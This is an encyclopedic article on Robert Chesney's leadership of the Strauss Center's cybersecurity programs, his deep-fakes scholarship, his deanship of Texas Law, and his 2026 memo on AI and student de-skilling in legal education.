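# Robert Chesney at the Strauss Center and as dean of the University of Texas School of Law

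## The Strauss Center and Chesney's appointment as director

The Robert Strauss Center for International Security and Law is a research center at the University of Texas at Austin. It supports scholars and students who work on cybersecurity, intelligence, space policy, the US-Mexico border and other security questions, and it hosts public events. Robert Chesney, a law professor who goes by Bobby, directed the center from January 2014 to mid-2022. On July 1, 2022, he became dean of the University of Texas School of Law (Texas Law), and his deputy, Adam Klein, succeeded him as director.

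The center's work on cybersecurity and technology policy grew in those eight and a half years. How much of that growth is due to Chesney depends partly on what the center did before he arrived and partly on how much its director can decide.

### Founding and governance

The university announced the center's opening in September 2007, with $7.5 million in gifts. Robert S. Strauss gave $5 million, and Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, the law firm he founded in 1945, gave the rest. Akin Gump's *University of Texas Announces Opening of Robert S. Strauss Center* (2007) described the gifts as the start of a $25 million campaign. Strauss was a Texas lawyer who chaired the Democratic National Committee from 1972 to 1977 and then served President Jimmy Carter as trade representative and Middle East envoy. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, sent him to Moscow in 1991 as ambassador to the Soviet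 Union and later to Russia, according to the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Strauss died in March 2014, two months after Chesney took over. In a tribute in the Strauss Center's *Honoring a Legacy* (2014), Chesney praised him for putting pragmatic solutions ahead of partisan advantage.

The center dates itself to 2007, when it opened, but the idea for it dates to 2004. The Daily Texan's *Frank Gavin, director of Strauss Center, to leave for MIT* (2013) has the center beginning in 2004 and in place by 2006. The earlier date fits the history that Gavin, the center's second director, gave in its newsletter in *New Director Reflects on Strauss Center’s Beginnings* (2009). In the summer of 2004, Demetrius McDaniel, a partner at Akin Gump, approached the Lyndon B. Johnson Foundation about a gift in Strauss's honor. At about the same time, Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who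 had run the National Security Agency, and Bill Powers, then dean of the law school, were gathering colleagues over lunch to plan more research and teaching on global affairs. The two efforts merged in 2004 and 2005 with the university president's approval. Gavin gave most of the credit for turning the idea into an institution to two lawyers, Jim Langdon and Larry Temple.

The center belongs to the university as a whole rather than to the law school. The university's president chairs its eight-member board. The Strauss Center lists the other members as the provost; the deans of law, liberal arts and the Lyndon B. Johnson School of Public Affairs (the LBJ School); a professor emeritus; a retired Akin Gump partner; and the chairman of the Johnson foundation's trustees. In July 2022 the Strauss Center (2022) reported that the board, whose members included Inman and Temple, had unanimously appointed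 Klein as director. Powers, who had become president of the university by 2013, appointed Chesney, according to Chesney's CV.

*Organized Research Units*, a 2006 rule of the University of Texas System's regents, gives research units five functions: supporting research, spreading its results, offering students training, seeking outside money and performing public service. The director of such a center does not control faculty appointments or degrees, which remain with Texas Law and the university's other schools. Under the rule, a center that expects to handle at least $3 million a year needs approval from a vice chancellor of the university system, while a smaller one needs only the campus president's approval.

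Chesney held posts at the law school and the center at the same time, and his CV, Texas Law's *Robert (Bobby) Chesney*, with entries up to November 2021, describes both jobs. As the law school's associate dean for academic affairs, he oversaw the curriculum and sat on the budget, appointments and curriculum committees. At the center he set strategy, started and maintained 10 to 12 program areas, and managed five full-time staff as well as fellows and visitors. He supervised an annual budget of $1.5 million, which would put the center in the smaller class under the regents' rule if the figure covers all its funding. He also raised about $8.5 million from private donors and foundations after 2014, or a little over $1 million a year, so a director who could not attract donors would be able to start few programs.

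These are Chesney's own figures, from a document meant to show what he had led, but they fit a job with wide freedom over programs and events and a fairly small budget. They also suggest why it is hard to decide how much credit a director deserves for the center's work. The center's "Distinguished Scholars", whom it calls its intellectual core, are professors from across the campus. A director can invite them and pay for their projects, but their own schools hired them.

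### The center before 2014

The first director was James M. Lindsay, who came from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and went back there in 2009. Francis Gavin, a historian of US foreign policy and nuclear strategy, had been director of studies since 2007 and succeeded Lindsay. Both men were professors at the LBJ School. Chesney was the third director and the first from the law faculty.

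The Council on Foreign Relations' *James M. Lindsay* identifies Lindsay as the center's inaugural director, and Chesney was still teaching in North Carolina in 2007. Two online biographies, the Lieber Institute's *Prof Robert Chesney* and the AW Consortium's *Robert Chesney*, mistakenly give Chesney's former title as "Founding Director" of the center. They share most of their wording, so they probably derive from one text. The error may come from confusion with Integrated Cybersecurity Studies, the center's later cybersecurity program, which Chesney did found. Texas Law's *Robert M. Chesney* lists him as founder of the program and "director" of the center. The distinction matters here because a founding director could claim credit for everything the center did from the start, including its early work on technology.

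The Strauss Center's interest in technology and security was more than six years old when Chesney took office. The first leadership team it announced included Kenneth Flamm of the LBJ School as head of a Technology, Innovation and International Security Program (Strauss Center, 2007). Two months later, Jon and Rebecca Brumley gave $1 million for a chair at the center on how to keep science and technology from endangering global security. The university had in mind cases such as nuclear technology, which can light a city or destroy it, and gene-splitting, which can yield medicines or biological weapons (*University of Texas gets $1 million gift*, 2007). The gift was also to support work on fields such as genetics.

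When Gavin left, The Daily Texan reported that under him the center had brought hundreds of speakers to campus and paid for more than 250 students to do research and study abroad. Gavin thought one of the center's main successes was drawing talented people to Texas, and he put Chesney at the top of that list. These figures count activity over several years and can't be compared directly with the budget and staff numbers in Chesney's CV, but they show that he inherited a working institution with donors, a public profile and a record of funding students.

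Chesney inherited programs that leaned toward foreign policy. In its message on the change of director, the Strauss Center (2014) called its research on climate change and stability in Africa a "marquee" initiative. The center also ran the Crook Fellowships for students, a long-standing security speaker series and the Next Generation Project, a national effort on US global policy that Gavin had directed. The project's assembly in Houston that January discussed the use of drones, cyber tools and other surveillance technology inside the United States. Cybersecurity was thus already a conference subject, but neither the 2007 announcement nor the 2014 message mentions a standing program on it.

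The Intelligence Studies Project spans the change of directors. It is a joint venture of the Strauss Center and the Clements Center for National Security, another research center at the university. The two centers set it up in 2013 because they thought American universities paid too little attention to the intelligence agencies, according to the Intelligence Studies Project (2025). Its first product was a day-long workshop, which the Clements Center reported that October in *Clements and Strauss Directors Launch Intelligence Studies Project* (2013). Chesney took part with Will Inboden of the Clements Center. The guests included Amy Zegart of Stanford, Richard Betts of Columbia and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They discussed how intelligence work runs and possible reforms.

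Chesney helped to launch the project while Gavin was still director of the Strauss Center, though the university had already named Chesney as his successor. Steve Slick, the project's first director, started in 2014 and ran it for more than a decade.

### Chesney's career to 2013

Chesney comes from San Antonio. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 1997, clerked for two federal judges in New York, and was a litigation associate at Davis Polk & Wardwell there from 1999 to 2002. He then joined the law faculty of Wake Forest University in North Carolina, where he wrote mostly about terrorism prosecutions, military detention and government secrecy. He came to Texas Law as a visiting professor in 2008 and joined it permanently in 2009.

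He had also worked in government, mostly as an adviser. From May to August 2009 he advised the Justice Department's Detention Policy Task Force, which reviewed how the United States should hold people it captured in counterterrorism operations. Between 2006 and 2013 he served on the Intelligence Science Board and the Advanced Technology Board, two panels that advised the intelligence agencies. He testified before committees of Congress on state secrets, detention and drone strikes. He also co-founded Lawfare, a website of news and analysis on national security law, and became associate dean at Texas Law in 2011.

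By 2013 Chesney had been bringing people together for a decade, a less conspicuous part of his record but one more relevant to running a center. In 2003 he started an email list on national security law that grew to 1,400 members. In 2008 he organized a workshop at Wake Forest for ten military lawyers and ten law professors. He made it an annual event and held it in Austin twice in its first three years. In September 2008, within weeks of arriving at Texas, he moderated a panel at an event the Strauss Center co-sponsored, and he later became one of the center's Distinguished Scholars.

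Chesney's scholarship often returned to the problem that technology and strategy change faster than the law governing security agencies. Much of that law relies on categories. For example, Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the armed forces and Title 50 covers much of intelligence work, with different rules on who must approve an operation and which congressional committees must be told about it. In a 2012 article on this divide, Chesney traced how the work of soldiers and intelligence officers had grown more similar, especially after the September 11 attacks, so that an operation might fit either category, or neither very well. He proposed reforms meant to serve both security and democratic accountability.

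Two publications from 2013 developed the idea further. *Beyond the Battlefield, Beyond al Qaeda* argued that the broad agreement on counterterrorism policy that had emerged between 2009 and 2011 would not last, because strategic and technological trends were undermining it. The other was an essay on computer operations by the military and the intelligence agencies. It covered when the president must authorize them, how Congress oversees them, and whether any statute allows them to break international law. A 2019 biography from Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, still described his work in nearly the same terms.

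When the university appointed Chesney director, before the center turned to cybersecurity, he was a terrorism and intelligence lawyer who had begun to write about cyber operations. Of the publications on his CV from before 2014, only the computer operations essay is mainly about cyber matters, and far more concern detention and terrorism cases.

### The 2013 appointment

News came in September 2013 that Chesney would replace Gavin, who was leaving in January for a new chair in nuclear security policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a statement published in Texas Law's *UT Law School's Robert Chesney Appointed New Director*, Powers called Chesney a recognized expert on the law of "terrorism, intelligence, and national security" and noted that institutions and the press often sought his views.

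Chesney described broad aims for the center. He said that modern security problems "require interdisciplinary solutions" and that the center's special role was to bring together professors and students from across the university and connect them with experts in government and the private sector. He expected both the university and the public to benefit, and he praised the center's work under Gavin. He announced no new program and set no target for money or staff, so there is no published plan from 2013 to compare with his later work. He did not single out cybersecurity as a priority in his statement.

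When Chesney took over in January 2014, the center had a new associate director, Ashley Moran, who had worked abroad on legal and democratic reform. Besides the Intelligence Studies Project, it listed a Mexico Security Initiative and an Energy and Security Program as in the works, and it planned a public conference on the NSA for that spring. The center said its list of activities was certain to change.

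## How cybersecurity and technology work grew, 2014 to 2022

Between 2014 and 2022, the Strauss Center started programs, raised money, created courses, hired staff and published work in cybersecurity. Courses and grants provide the best evidence of a shift toward the subject. The evidence from staffing is weaker, because there is no 2013 figure to compare with Chesney's count of five full-time employees. Publications are hard to attribute to the center, because a professor who runs a center also writes as a scholar and might have written the same things without it.

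### Integrated Cybersecurity Studies

Two years after Chesney became director, the center started a program called Integrated Cybersecurity Studies. Chesney (2016) announced it on January 12 in *Going Dark, Hacking Back, Botnet Takedowns, and More*. The program aimed to create courses that combined computer science, law, engineering, public policy and business, and to encourage research and hold events on cybersecurity questions of national importance. Chesney expected to hire at least one fellow.

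The program opened with a conference at the law school on February 5 and 6. The first day's agenda covered disputes over whether encryption leaves investigators unable to read messages they need (the "going dark" debate), how far the law should restrict researchers who look for security flaws, whether companies may hack back against intruders, and how to shut down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Speakers came from the Justice Department, the FBI, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union, among others. The second day was a workshop, co-sponsored by an American Bar Association committee, to help law professors in Austin and at other universities bring cyber issues into courses such as criminal law and the law of war.

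The courses took longer. In spring 2017 Andrew Woods, one of the center's cybersecurity fellows, taught a Tech Policy Lab for law students and graduate students in computer science. The Strauss Center's *Spring Highlights* (2017) described plans to offer much more the following academic year and make the university the country's leading place for "cybersecurity cross-training". Chesney would teach a core course on law, policy and institutions to graduate students from across the campus. Matt Tait would teach the technical essentials to students of law and policy. Tait had worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and for Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws.

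The program needed two courses because an engineer can usually follow a legal reading if the teacher explains what to look for, but a law student has a much harder time in a graduate computer science class, as Chesney (2018) argued in *Teaching 'Cybersecurity Law and Policy'*. His own course met for two hours a week over 14 weeks and ended with a team crisis exercise. He found the time too short and planned a longer, three-credit version for that fall, which he had heard would also be easier for students from other schools to take. By January 2021 the class included engineers, computer scientists and business students, he told Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation in *Hewlett's Five Questions With Bobby Chesney* (2021).

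### The casebook

Chesney's syllabus for the core course was 58 pages long in March 2018 and included explanations and questions for each reading. Chesney (2018) posted a second version that December, and in March 2020 he turned the material into a free online textbook. The August 2021 revision, *Cybersecurity Law, Policy, and Institutions (version 3.1)*, is 274 pages long.

He thought cybersecurity law resembled environmental law in the 1970s, a suddenly urgent subject that cut across science, business and government and had no settled boundaries. He told Sugarman that the hardest part of writing the book was finding a framework that could cover topics as different as insurance coverage and military operations against the Islamic State. His framework starts from the premise that every society wants to minimize hostile hacking. But it also wants to catch criminals and win wars, so it may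 allow certain institutions to hack.

Most of the book is about defense. It covers how a government can punish attackers, through prosecutions or measures against foreign states, and how it can push potential victims to protect themselves, through regulation, lawsuits, insurance and the sharing of information about threats. It also covers how to contain the damage when an attack succeeds. The rest of the book is about hacking that the law permits or might permit police, intelligence agencies and armed forces to do, and about whether private companies should be able to strike back.

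The book therefore treats breaking into a computer as a crime in one half and a possible policy tool in the other, depending on who does it and under what authority. Chesney had asked much the same question about soldiers and intelligence officers in his 2012 article. The framework makes conflicts between the two halves easier to see, but Chesney described the course behind the book as an introduction, largely from an American point of view, with less depth on each topic than a specialized class would offer.

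The book had readers outside Texas. Chesney counted more than 5,000 downloads by January 2021, and the total on its official page later reached 16,720. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "fantastic" in *Cybersecurity Law Casebook* (Schneier on Security, 2020), and a law course at George Mason University assigned its introduction to key terms. Chesney wrote the book for the center's program, with that program's outside funding, so it counts as the center's work as well as his own.

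### Fellows, a contest and a degree

Chesney's class is part of the Cyber Fellows program for graduate students. Fellows must complete at least four approved courses, including one technical and one non-technical, with a grade of at least 3.0 in each graded course, according to the Strauss Center's *Cybersecurity Student Fellows*. Students without a computing background can meet the technical requirement through an introductory course the center created for them, while students who have that background can take a graduate class in computer science or engineering. Fellows also receive mentoring and can apply for research and travel money.

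The center pays for a few new courses, adds others that the university already teaches, and certifies the students who finish. This arrangement suits the center because it cannot appoint professors or grant degrees. In 2021 Chesney thought it was too early to judge the certificate's effect on careers, since many of the students were still at the university, but he mentioned a policy student who had played a key role in a diplomatic effort on cybersecurity during a summer at a US embassy.

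The center also sent students to Cyber 9/12, a contest run by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Teams of four recommend policy responses to a fictional cyber crisis, which gets worse as they advance. In March 2017 a Texas team of two law students, a policy student and an engineering student finished ahead of 38 others to reach the national final. Not everyone could travel to Washington, so the center suggested a regional round in Austin. The first took place on January 10 and 11, 2019, with thirteen teams, including the US Military Academy and Brown University. The Strauss Center's *2019 Cyber 9/12 Challenge* (2019) also lists Texas A&M and Houston.

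In 2020 Texas Law added a cybersecurity concentration to its Master of Laws (LLM), a one-year degree usually taken after a first law degree. LLM GUIDE's *University of Texas School of Law Launches New LLM Concentration in Cybersecurity* (2020) listed five required courses, including one in Chesney's subject, a technical introduction and one in privacy law. The degree takes 24 credit hours, 12 of them in the concentration, and Texas Law makes everyone admitted to the concentration a fellow of the Strauss Center.

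Chesney supervised the concentration, and the Strauss Center's *Cybersecurity LLM degree* listed him as both director of the center and the law school's associate dean for academic affairs. His role as associate dean probably mattered more to the concentration, since the associate dean oversaw the curriculum. A director from another part of the university would have had to persuade the associate dean.

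### Hewlett's money and the wider turn to cybersecurity

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a California philanthropy, supported Integrated Cybersecurity Studies through its Cyber Initiative, a grant program for cybersecurity policy. The foundation made four awards totaling $880,000, recorded in its entries titled *University of Texas at Austin* from 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020.

| Date awarded | Amount | Term |
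|---|---:|---|
| October 4, 2017 | $150,000 | 12 months |
| August 14, 2018 | $250,000 | 12 months |
| October 8, 2019 | $450,000 | 24 months |
| July 21, 2020 | $30,000 | 18 months |
| **Total** | **$880,000** | |

The Hewlett Foundation's 2017 award was to "continue to support" the program, which implies an earlier grant. That was probably the 12-month award in another Hewlett entry, which has nearly the same wording but without "continue". In September 2022, after Chesney had left the directorship, the foundation gave another $300,000 for a separate project offering free cybersecurity help to nonprofits and small businesses (the Hewlett Foundation's *University of Texas at Austin* (2022)).

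The four grants average a little over $200,000 a year, roughly a seventh of the $1.5 million annual budget listed in Chesney's CV. That was significant for the center but minor for Hewlett, which gave $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). The whole initiative cost $163.6 million over ten years.

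The timing of Hewlett's cybersecurity initiative supports another explanation for the center's growth, that funders and universities were turning to cybersecurity anyway. Hewlett began the initiative in 2014, two years before Chesney announced his program, because it saw too few people who were expert in both technology and policy. It later committed another $50 million over five years, as Inside Philanthropy reported in *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. In February 2016, the month of the Austin conference, Virginia Tech (2016) announced a $500,000 Hewlett grant for a program with almost the same purpose. Its organizers also worried that students learned either the technology or the policy, but not both.

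Other law schools were also adding cybersecurity to their LLM programs. The University of Maryland added a cybersecurity specialization to its LLM five years before Texas did (LLM GUIDE, *University of Maryland Launches LLM Specializations in Cybersecurity and Crisis Management*, 2015). The University of Southern California announced an LLM in privacy law and cybersecurity in October 2019 (USC Gould School of Law, *USC Gould launches LLM degree in privacy law and cybersecurity*, 2019). When Texas followed, LLM GUIDE described it as joining a growing group.

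In 2018 Chesney wrote that the Hewlett Foundation had played "the critical role" in helping professors design courses on cybersecurity law and policy. But he was thanking his own funder and writing about a project that many professors shared, so the remark does not establish how much Hewlett did at Texas. Interviewees in the 2023 evaluation agreed that the increase in academic programs was at least partly due to the initiative. That finding also calls for caution, because Hewlett commissioned the evaluation and much of its evidence came from interviews with grantees and foundation staff.

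Texas would probably have had some kind of cybersecurity program by 2020 even under a different director, because so many other universities were building them. That trend is a much weaker explanation for why the program was at the Strauss Center, which had none before 2014, or why it took the form it did. Chesney designed and taught the core course, wrote its textbook and supervised the LLM. A foundation looking for programs to support also needed someone at Texas to run one, and he had been organizing workshops for law professors since 2008. It seems fair to credit him with the program's design and much of its early progress, and the wider trend with making money and students easier to find.

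### Artificial intelligence

Chesney had a smaller part in the center's AI program, the Consortium on Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Derek Jinks, a Texas law professor, directed the consortium, which was meant to bring together people from universities, industry and government to study the legal and ethical problems of AI and robots. CXOTalk's *Kay Firth-Butterfield, University of Texas, Austin* names Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister who also led an AI company's ethics panel, as a co-founder.

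It was active by March 11, 2017. That day, Jinks and Firth-Butterfield took part in a center panel on what designers of autonomous systems should consider before building them. The panel was held at South by Southwest, Austin's annual festival of technology, film and music. The other two panelists came from the IEEE, an engineering association that also sets technical standards. The center then joined the IEEE in planning a closed meeting in Austin that June to revise a guide to ethical design for engineers.

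Most of the consortium's visible output was events like these. Later ones listed on the Strauss Center's program page include a discussion of how governments buy AI and a talk by Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology. The latest appear to date from spring 2022, near the end of Chesney's directorship. UT Austin still listed the consortium on its "Year of AI" website in 2024, so it survived at least in name. It did not lead to anything comparable to the cybersecurity program's courses, fellowships and degree.

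### Chesney's work on deep fakes

Chesney's own writing on AI had more substance than the consortium's events, but it was not the center's work. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), Chesney and Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, examined realistic but false images, video and audio made with machine learning. They explained a technique in which one neural network produces fakes while another evaluates how well they match real examples, so that the fakes keep improving. They expected such tools to spread quickly, because making a fake requires knowledge rather than a scarce material such as plutonium. They also expected the fakes to spread through social media, since people like to share what is negative and new.

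They predicted extortion, ruined reputations and fake sex videos whose victims would mostly be women. They were especially concerned about fakes released just before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as an election. They also described a harm that requires no fake, the "liar's dividend". Once people know that video can be faked, someone caught in a genuine recording can call it a deep fake and hope to be believed. Warning the public makes this excuse more plausible, which complicates efforts to solve the problem through education.

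Chesney and Citron rejected a general ban on deepfakes because it would threaten satire, art and teaching, and because the US Constitution protects many false statements. Victims could already sue for defamation, but often they would not know who had made the fake, or the maker would be abroad. Chesney and Citron therefore proposed changing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Companies would keep that protection only if they took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses of their services.

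They suggested caps on damages, an expiry date for the change, and a rule that victims must complain to the platform before suing, because nervous companies might otherwise delete lawful speech. What counted as reasonable would depend on the technology available, and since they thought reliable detection was a long way off, the rule might have required little at first. They also wanted a new declaration of national emergency to address foreign propaganda. It would let the president impose economic sanctions on those who spread false information in US politics, even if they had not hacked anything. They did not think any of these measures would be enough alone.

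The proposal on Section 230 built on earlier work by Citron and Benjamin Wittes. In the acknowledgments, the authors thanked Ward Farnsworth, then dean of Texas Law, for supporting the research. They identified Chesney by his law school chair and as a co-founder of Lawfare, but did not mention the Strauss Center. The article raised Chesney's profile in technology policy, and perhaps the center's indirectly, but it does not show what the center could produce.

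On December 1, 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Chesney one of the first 23 members of a committee to advise its director, along with technology executives, security researchers and the mayor of Austin (CISA 2021). The agency listed him by his law school chair, while the Clements Center's *Bobby Chesney appointed to CISA's new Cybersecurity Advisory Committee* (2021) introduced him as the Strauss Center's director. Eight years earlier, the university had presented him as an expert on terrorism, intelligence and national security. The appointment is a sign of how far his reputation had moved toward cybersecurity, but it came too late to have caused the center's growth.

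### A new technology program in 2021

The Strauss Center widened its technology work again in June 2021, when it created the Program on Technology, Security, and Global Affairs. It brought in Adam Klein as director. Klein was a former chairman of the federal board that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy. He would study how governments use emerging technologies for security and how their choices affect US interests and alliances, according to the center's *Adam Klein Joins Strauss as Director of New Program* (2021). Chesney called the program "timely and essential".

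Integrated Cybersecurity Studies had focused mostly on teaching. The new program gave more weight to policy research and covered technology well beyond computer security. It also depended less on other parts of the university than the LLM had. Chesney was fairly clearly responsible for adding it, since starting programs and managing staff were part of his job as director, although interest in the subject was growing everywhere. Klein became the center's deputy director at the same time and taught at the law school as a lecturer.

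The center was also expanding outside technology. That September, it and the Clements Center started a program on Asia, which they announced in *Strauss and Clements Announce the Launch of the Asia Policy Program* (2021).

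## Chesney's appointment as dean and the roles kept at the center

On May 10, 2022, the university announced that it had chosen Chesney as the next dean of Texas Law. He would succeed Ward Farnsworth, who was stepping down after ten years. On May 31 Chesney named four professors as associate deans, as Texas Law reported in *Dean-Designate Chesney Announces New Associate Deans*. Susan Morse took over Chesney's job in academic affairs, Melissa Wasserman took research, and Eden Harrington took experiential education, which includes the school's clinics. Shavonne Henderson became associate dean for diversity, equity, inclusion and belonging. All four started with Chesney on July 1.

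### The university's reasons

In Texas Law's *Robert Chesney Appointed Dean of the School of Law*, the university explained its choice mostly by his work for the law school and the wider campus. As associate dean since 2011, Chesney had overseen the curriculum, promoted good teaching and helped manage the school through the COVID-19 pandemic. He had also co-chaired the planning for the university's ten-year strategic plan. The university also mentioned his courses, his scholarship and his strong relationships with students, staff and alumni.

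One reason concerned the center. The university wrote that Chesney had "presided over an extraordinary period of programmatic and financial success" there, and gave the cybersecurity program as its example. This is close to an official verdict on his directorship, but it comes from the university that had just appointed him, in an announcement meant to introduce him, and it includes no figures for the center's growth. The president, Jay Hartzell, and the provost, Sharon Wood, also praised him in the announcement. Both sat on the center's board, so they knew its work and had an interest in its looking successful, but their praise was about the law school. Chesney had also been an associate dean for eleven years and would have been a natural candidate even without the center.

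### A larger job

At the center, Chesney had managed five full-time employees and a $1.5 million budget. The law school has more than 900 students, according to Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), and about 25,000 alumni. Texas Law's *Leadership* lists 14 people besides the dean. They run admissions and financial aid, student affairs, career services, the budget, fundraising and the library, among other areas.

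The dean also has a say over the faculty, which a center director does not. When Chesney named his associate deans, he said the group of research professors without tenure would soon grow, and the outgoing associate dean for research agreed to support them.

The law school also raises far more money than the center. It raised more than $140 million under Farnsworth as part of a university campaign, while Chesney counted about $8.5 million raised for the center. The two totals cover different periods, but the size of the difference suggests that a dean can give little time to any one center.

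Some of the dean's work lies outside the university. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court was reconsidering who may take the state's bar exam and what role the American Bar Association should play in deciding that. Chesney (2025) sent the justices his comments as dean.

### What Chesney gave up and what he kept

Chesney gave up the directorship but stayed at the Strauss Center. When the center announced Klein's appointment, it said Chesney would continue to lead its cybersecurity work. In November 2026 it still listed Chesney, the law school's dean, as "Cybersecurity and National Security Law Program Lead". It listed someone else as the lead for its cybersecurity clinic, so Chesney's title does not cover the daily running of all its cybersecurity work.

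As dean, Chesney also sits on the Strauss Center's board, so he helps oversee an institution he used to manage. He was on the board when it chose his successor there.

David Springer had taken over the core cybersecurity course from Chesney by fall 2022, Chesney's first term as dean. UT Austin School of Information's *David Springer* lists him as the course's teacher that term and again in fall 2023, and the Strauss Center's *For Students* lists him for fall 2025. Springer, a 2016 graduate of Texas Law, teaches part-time and works as a cybersecurity lawyer for a technology company. Before law school he was an intelligence officer and served in Afghanistan, according to Texas Law's *David Barton Springer*. In a June 2026 memo to his faculty, *AI and Legal Education* (2026), Chesney wrote that his teaching would have room for improvement "if I were still teaching".

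The course kept Chesney's design. The fall 2022 syllabus, Texas Law's *Cybersecurity Law & Policy* (2022), follows his casebook in order, with 20 assignments on defense and then six on permitted hacking. The course still used the book in fall 2026, according to Texas Law's *Cybersecurity Law & Policy* (2026). That listing also calls the cybersecurity program "Hewlett Foundation-funded", but Texas Law's *Cybersecurity Law & Policy* (2023) used the same description, so it is poor evidence of who pays for the program now.

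Chesney had written down enough of the course for a practicing lawyer to take it over within weeks of his becoming dean. The program would have been much more vulnerable when he left if it had needed its founder in the classroom.

Online information about Chesney may be out of date. His biography on The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, still lists him as the center's director and the law school's associate dean. The Strauss Center's own profile gives his current title but still lists cybersecurity, evidence and several other subjects as ones he teaches. A database of law deans gives his term as July 1, 2022 to August 24, 2025, but the second date is probably when someone last updated the entry. Chesney signed the 2026 memo as dean, and Texas Law still named him as dean at the start of December 2026.

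### The 2026 memo on AI in teaching

Chesney sent the eight-page memo on June 16, 2026. He argued that law schools can teach students both to use AI and to reason as lawyers, because the lawyers most likely to do well will be good at both. The school had to decide what to teach about AI, how to keep its grading honest, and how to stop students from using AI to avoid the work that makes them good lawyers.

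Chesney listed what he wanted graduates to know about AI. They should understand how AI models are made, what they cost to use, how to connect them to other tools and data sources, and why their output must be checked. In legal work, graduates should be able to produce useful, verified work, explain why they chose a particular tool, and recognize when using it might breach a court's rules or put a client's confidences at risk. The school would teach some of this in existing courses, such as first-year legal research and writing, and the rest in noncredit training sessions.

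After long discussions before the 2025–26 academic year, the faculty had already replaced almost all take-home exams with in-class exams on software that blocks AI. Some professors became interested in oral exams. Seminar papers remained a problem because students write them over months and outside class. A few professors required students to document how they used AI and graded them partly on how well they used it. Chesney thought this might satisfy some of his colleagues but not those who wanted to keep AI out, and he asked anyone with a better idea to share it.

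The third part of the memo is about "cognitive de-skilling", the possibility that people lose an ability once a machine does the work for them. Chesney did not think every such loss mattered. He saw no reason to regret the loss of a skill he learned in the 1990s, using printed volumes to check whether a case was still good law. He was also enthusiastic about using AI to create practice exams and as a patient tutor that could question students instead of giving them answers.

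Chesney worried about how AI would affect students' preparation for class. Law students learn partly by working through difficult cases on their own. They have always had study guides and classmates' notes, but he expected AI to tempt more of them, more often, because it is always available, private, wide-ranging and able to answer follow-up questions. A school cannot reliably prevent this when students work unsupervised. He concluded that class time had become more valuable because it is the only setting in which a professor can be sure that students are thinking and speaking without AI. A lecture wastes that opportunity, so he asked faculty to rethink their methods and use more sustained Socratic questioning, in which the professor presses a student to explain and defend an answer. He also suggested keeping students off their screens during these exchanges.

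This was a request rather than a rule. An early version of Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) reported that faculty "must" emphasize Socratic questioning, but the final version said "should". Chesney told Bloomberg Government that the approach was "not top-down in the sense of mandating one-size-fits-all". Other schools had set firmer rules. The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, forbids students to use AI even to outline or edit work they submit for credit, and Columbia bans it from exams and graded papers. Chicago bans it from exams but lets students use it to brainstorm and proofread papers. Texas's changes to exams were less unusual, since the ABA Journal found professors elsewhere also turning to oral exams and locked-down software.

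Professors at other law schools soon responded. Daniel Linna of Northwestern agreed that de-skilling is a problem but doubted that Socratic teaching could do enough about it, because a student might be called on only one to three times in a course. He wanted schools to build AI tutors that would give students unlimited practice. Calling on students so rarely is a serious difficulty for Chesney's proposal, which depends on every student regularly reasoning aloud. Still, the chance of being called on gives students a reason to prepare for every class, even when they don't speak.

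Julian Nyarko of Stanford questioned how well anyone understands the risk. He pointed to a Cornell study in which people who used AI on one task did worse and gave up sooner on the next, and to a similar study at the University of Minnesota's law school that found no such harm. Chesney cited no experiments in the memo. He based his argument on what he expected students to do, and added that he would "love to be wrong about that".

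One reader, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *UT Law on AI* (2026), called the memo the "most thorough, serious, and clear-eyed" document any law school had produced on the subject. TaxProf Blog's *Legal Education Existentialism, No. 1* (2026), posted a day later, called the memo thoughtful but suggested that Chesney was avoiding the problem. His list of what good lawyers can do, such as analyze rigorously and exercise judgment, seemed to the blogger to describe the ambitions of twentieth-century legal education. The law professor Seth Chandler had written that Chesney was probably right that AI could not supply these abilities, "at least for 2026". If that changes, a school organized around protecting them will face a harder question than how to run a class.

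### Texas Law's AI programs

The memo is part of a wider strategy that also covers research on AI law and the school's own operations. Texas Law has two main AI programs, both run by people other than Chesney. Travis Wussow designed and leads the AI Skills Program, which provides the training sessions described in the memo. According to Texas Law, students learn general AI skills in the fall and how to use AI in legal work in the spring.

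The law school also pays for students to use Harvey and Legora, two AI platforms built for legal work. The university pays for campus-wide licenses to general models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so the dean deserves only part of the credit for students' access to AI. In the 2026–27 academic year, the law school also gave every first-year student an account on rubi, a training platform for business lawyers that now includes an AI mentor. Texas Law (2026) reported that more than 300 students had used rubi the year before.

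The AI Innovation and Law Program deals more with policy. Kevin Frazier, the school's first AI Innovation and Law Fellow, built and leads the program. Its student fellows, whom he calls "AI Wranglers", survey startups in Austin and advise on what the Texas Legislature could do to encourage AI, according to Seeligson's *Rewriting the Rules* (2026). The program has also published an inventory of beneficial uses of AI. Frazier studies how regulation can speed up AI adoption, according to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*, and he told Seeligson that he wanted policy to embrace innovation rather than slow AI down to the law's pace.

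Frazier also hosts *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI policy that Texas Law produces with Lawfare. Frazier and co-host Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director, announced it on July 2, 2025, in *Lawfare Presents* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2025). Their first episode was about the collapse of a proposed federal moratorium on AI regulation. A week before the 2026 midterm elections, Frazier recorded an episode at Emory University with the Georgia politician Stacey Abrams, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*.

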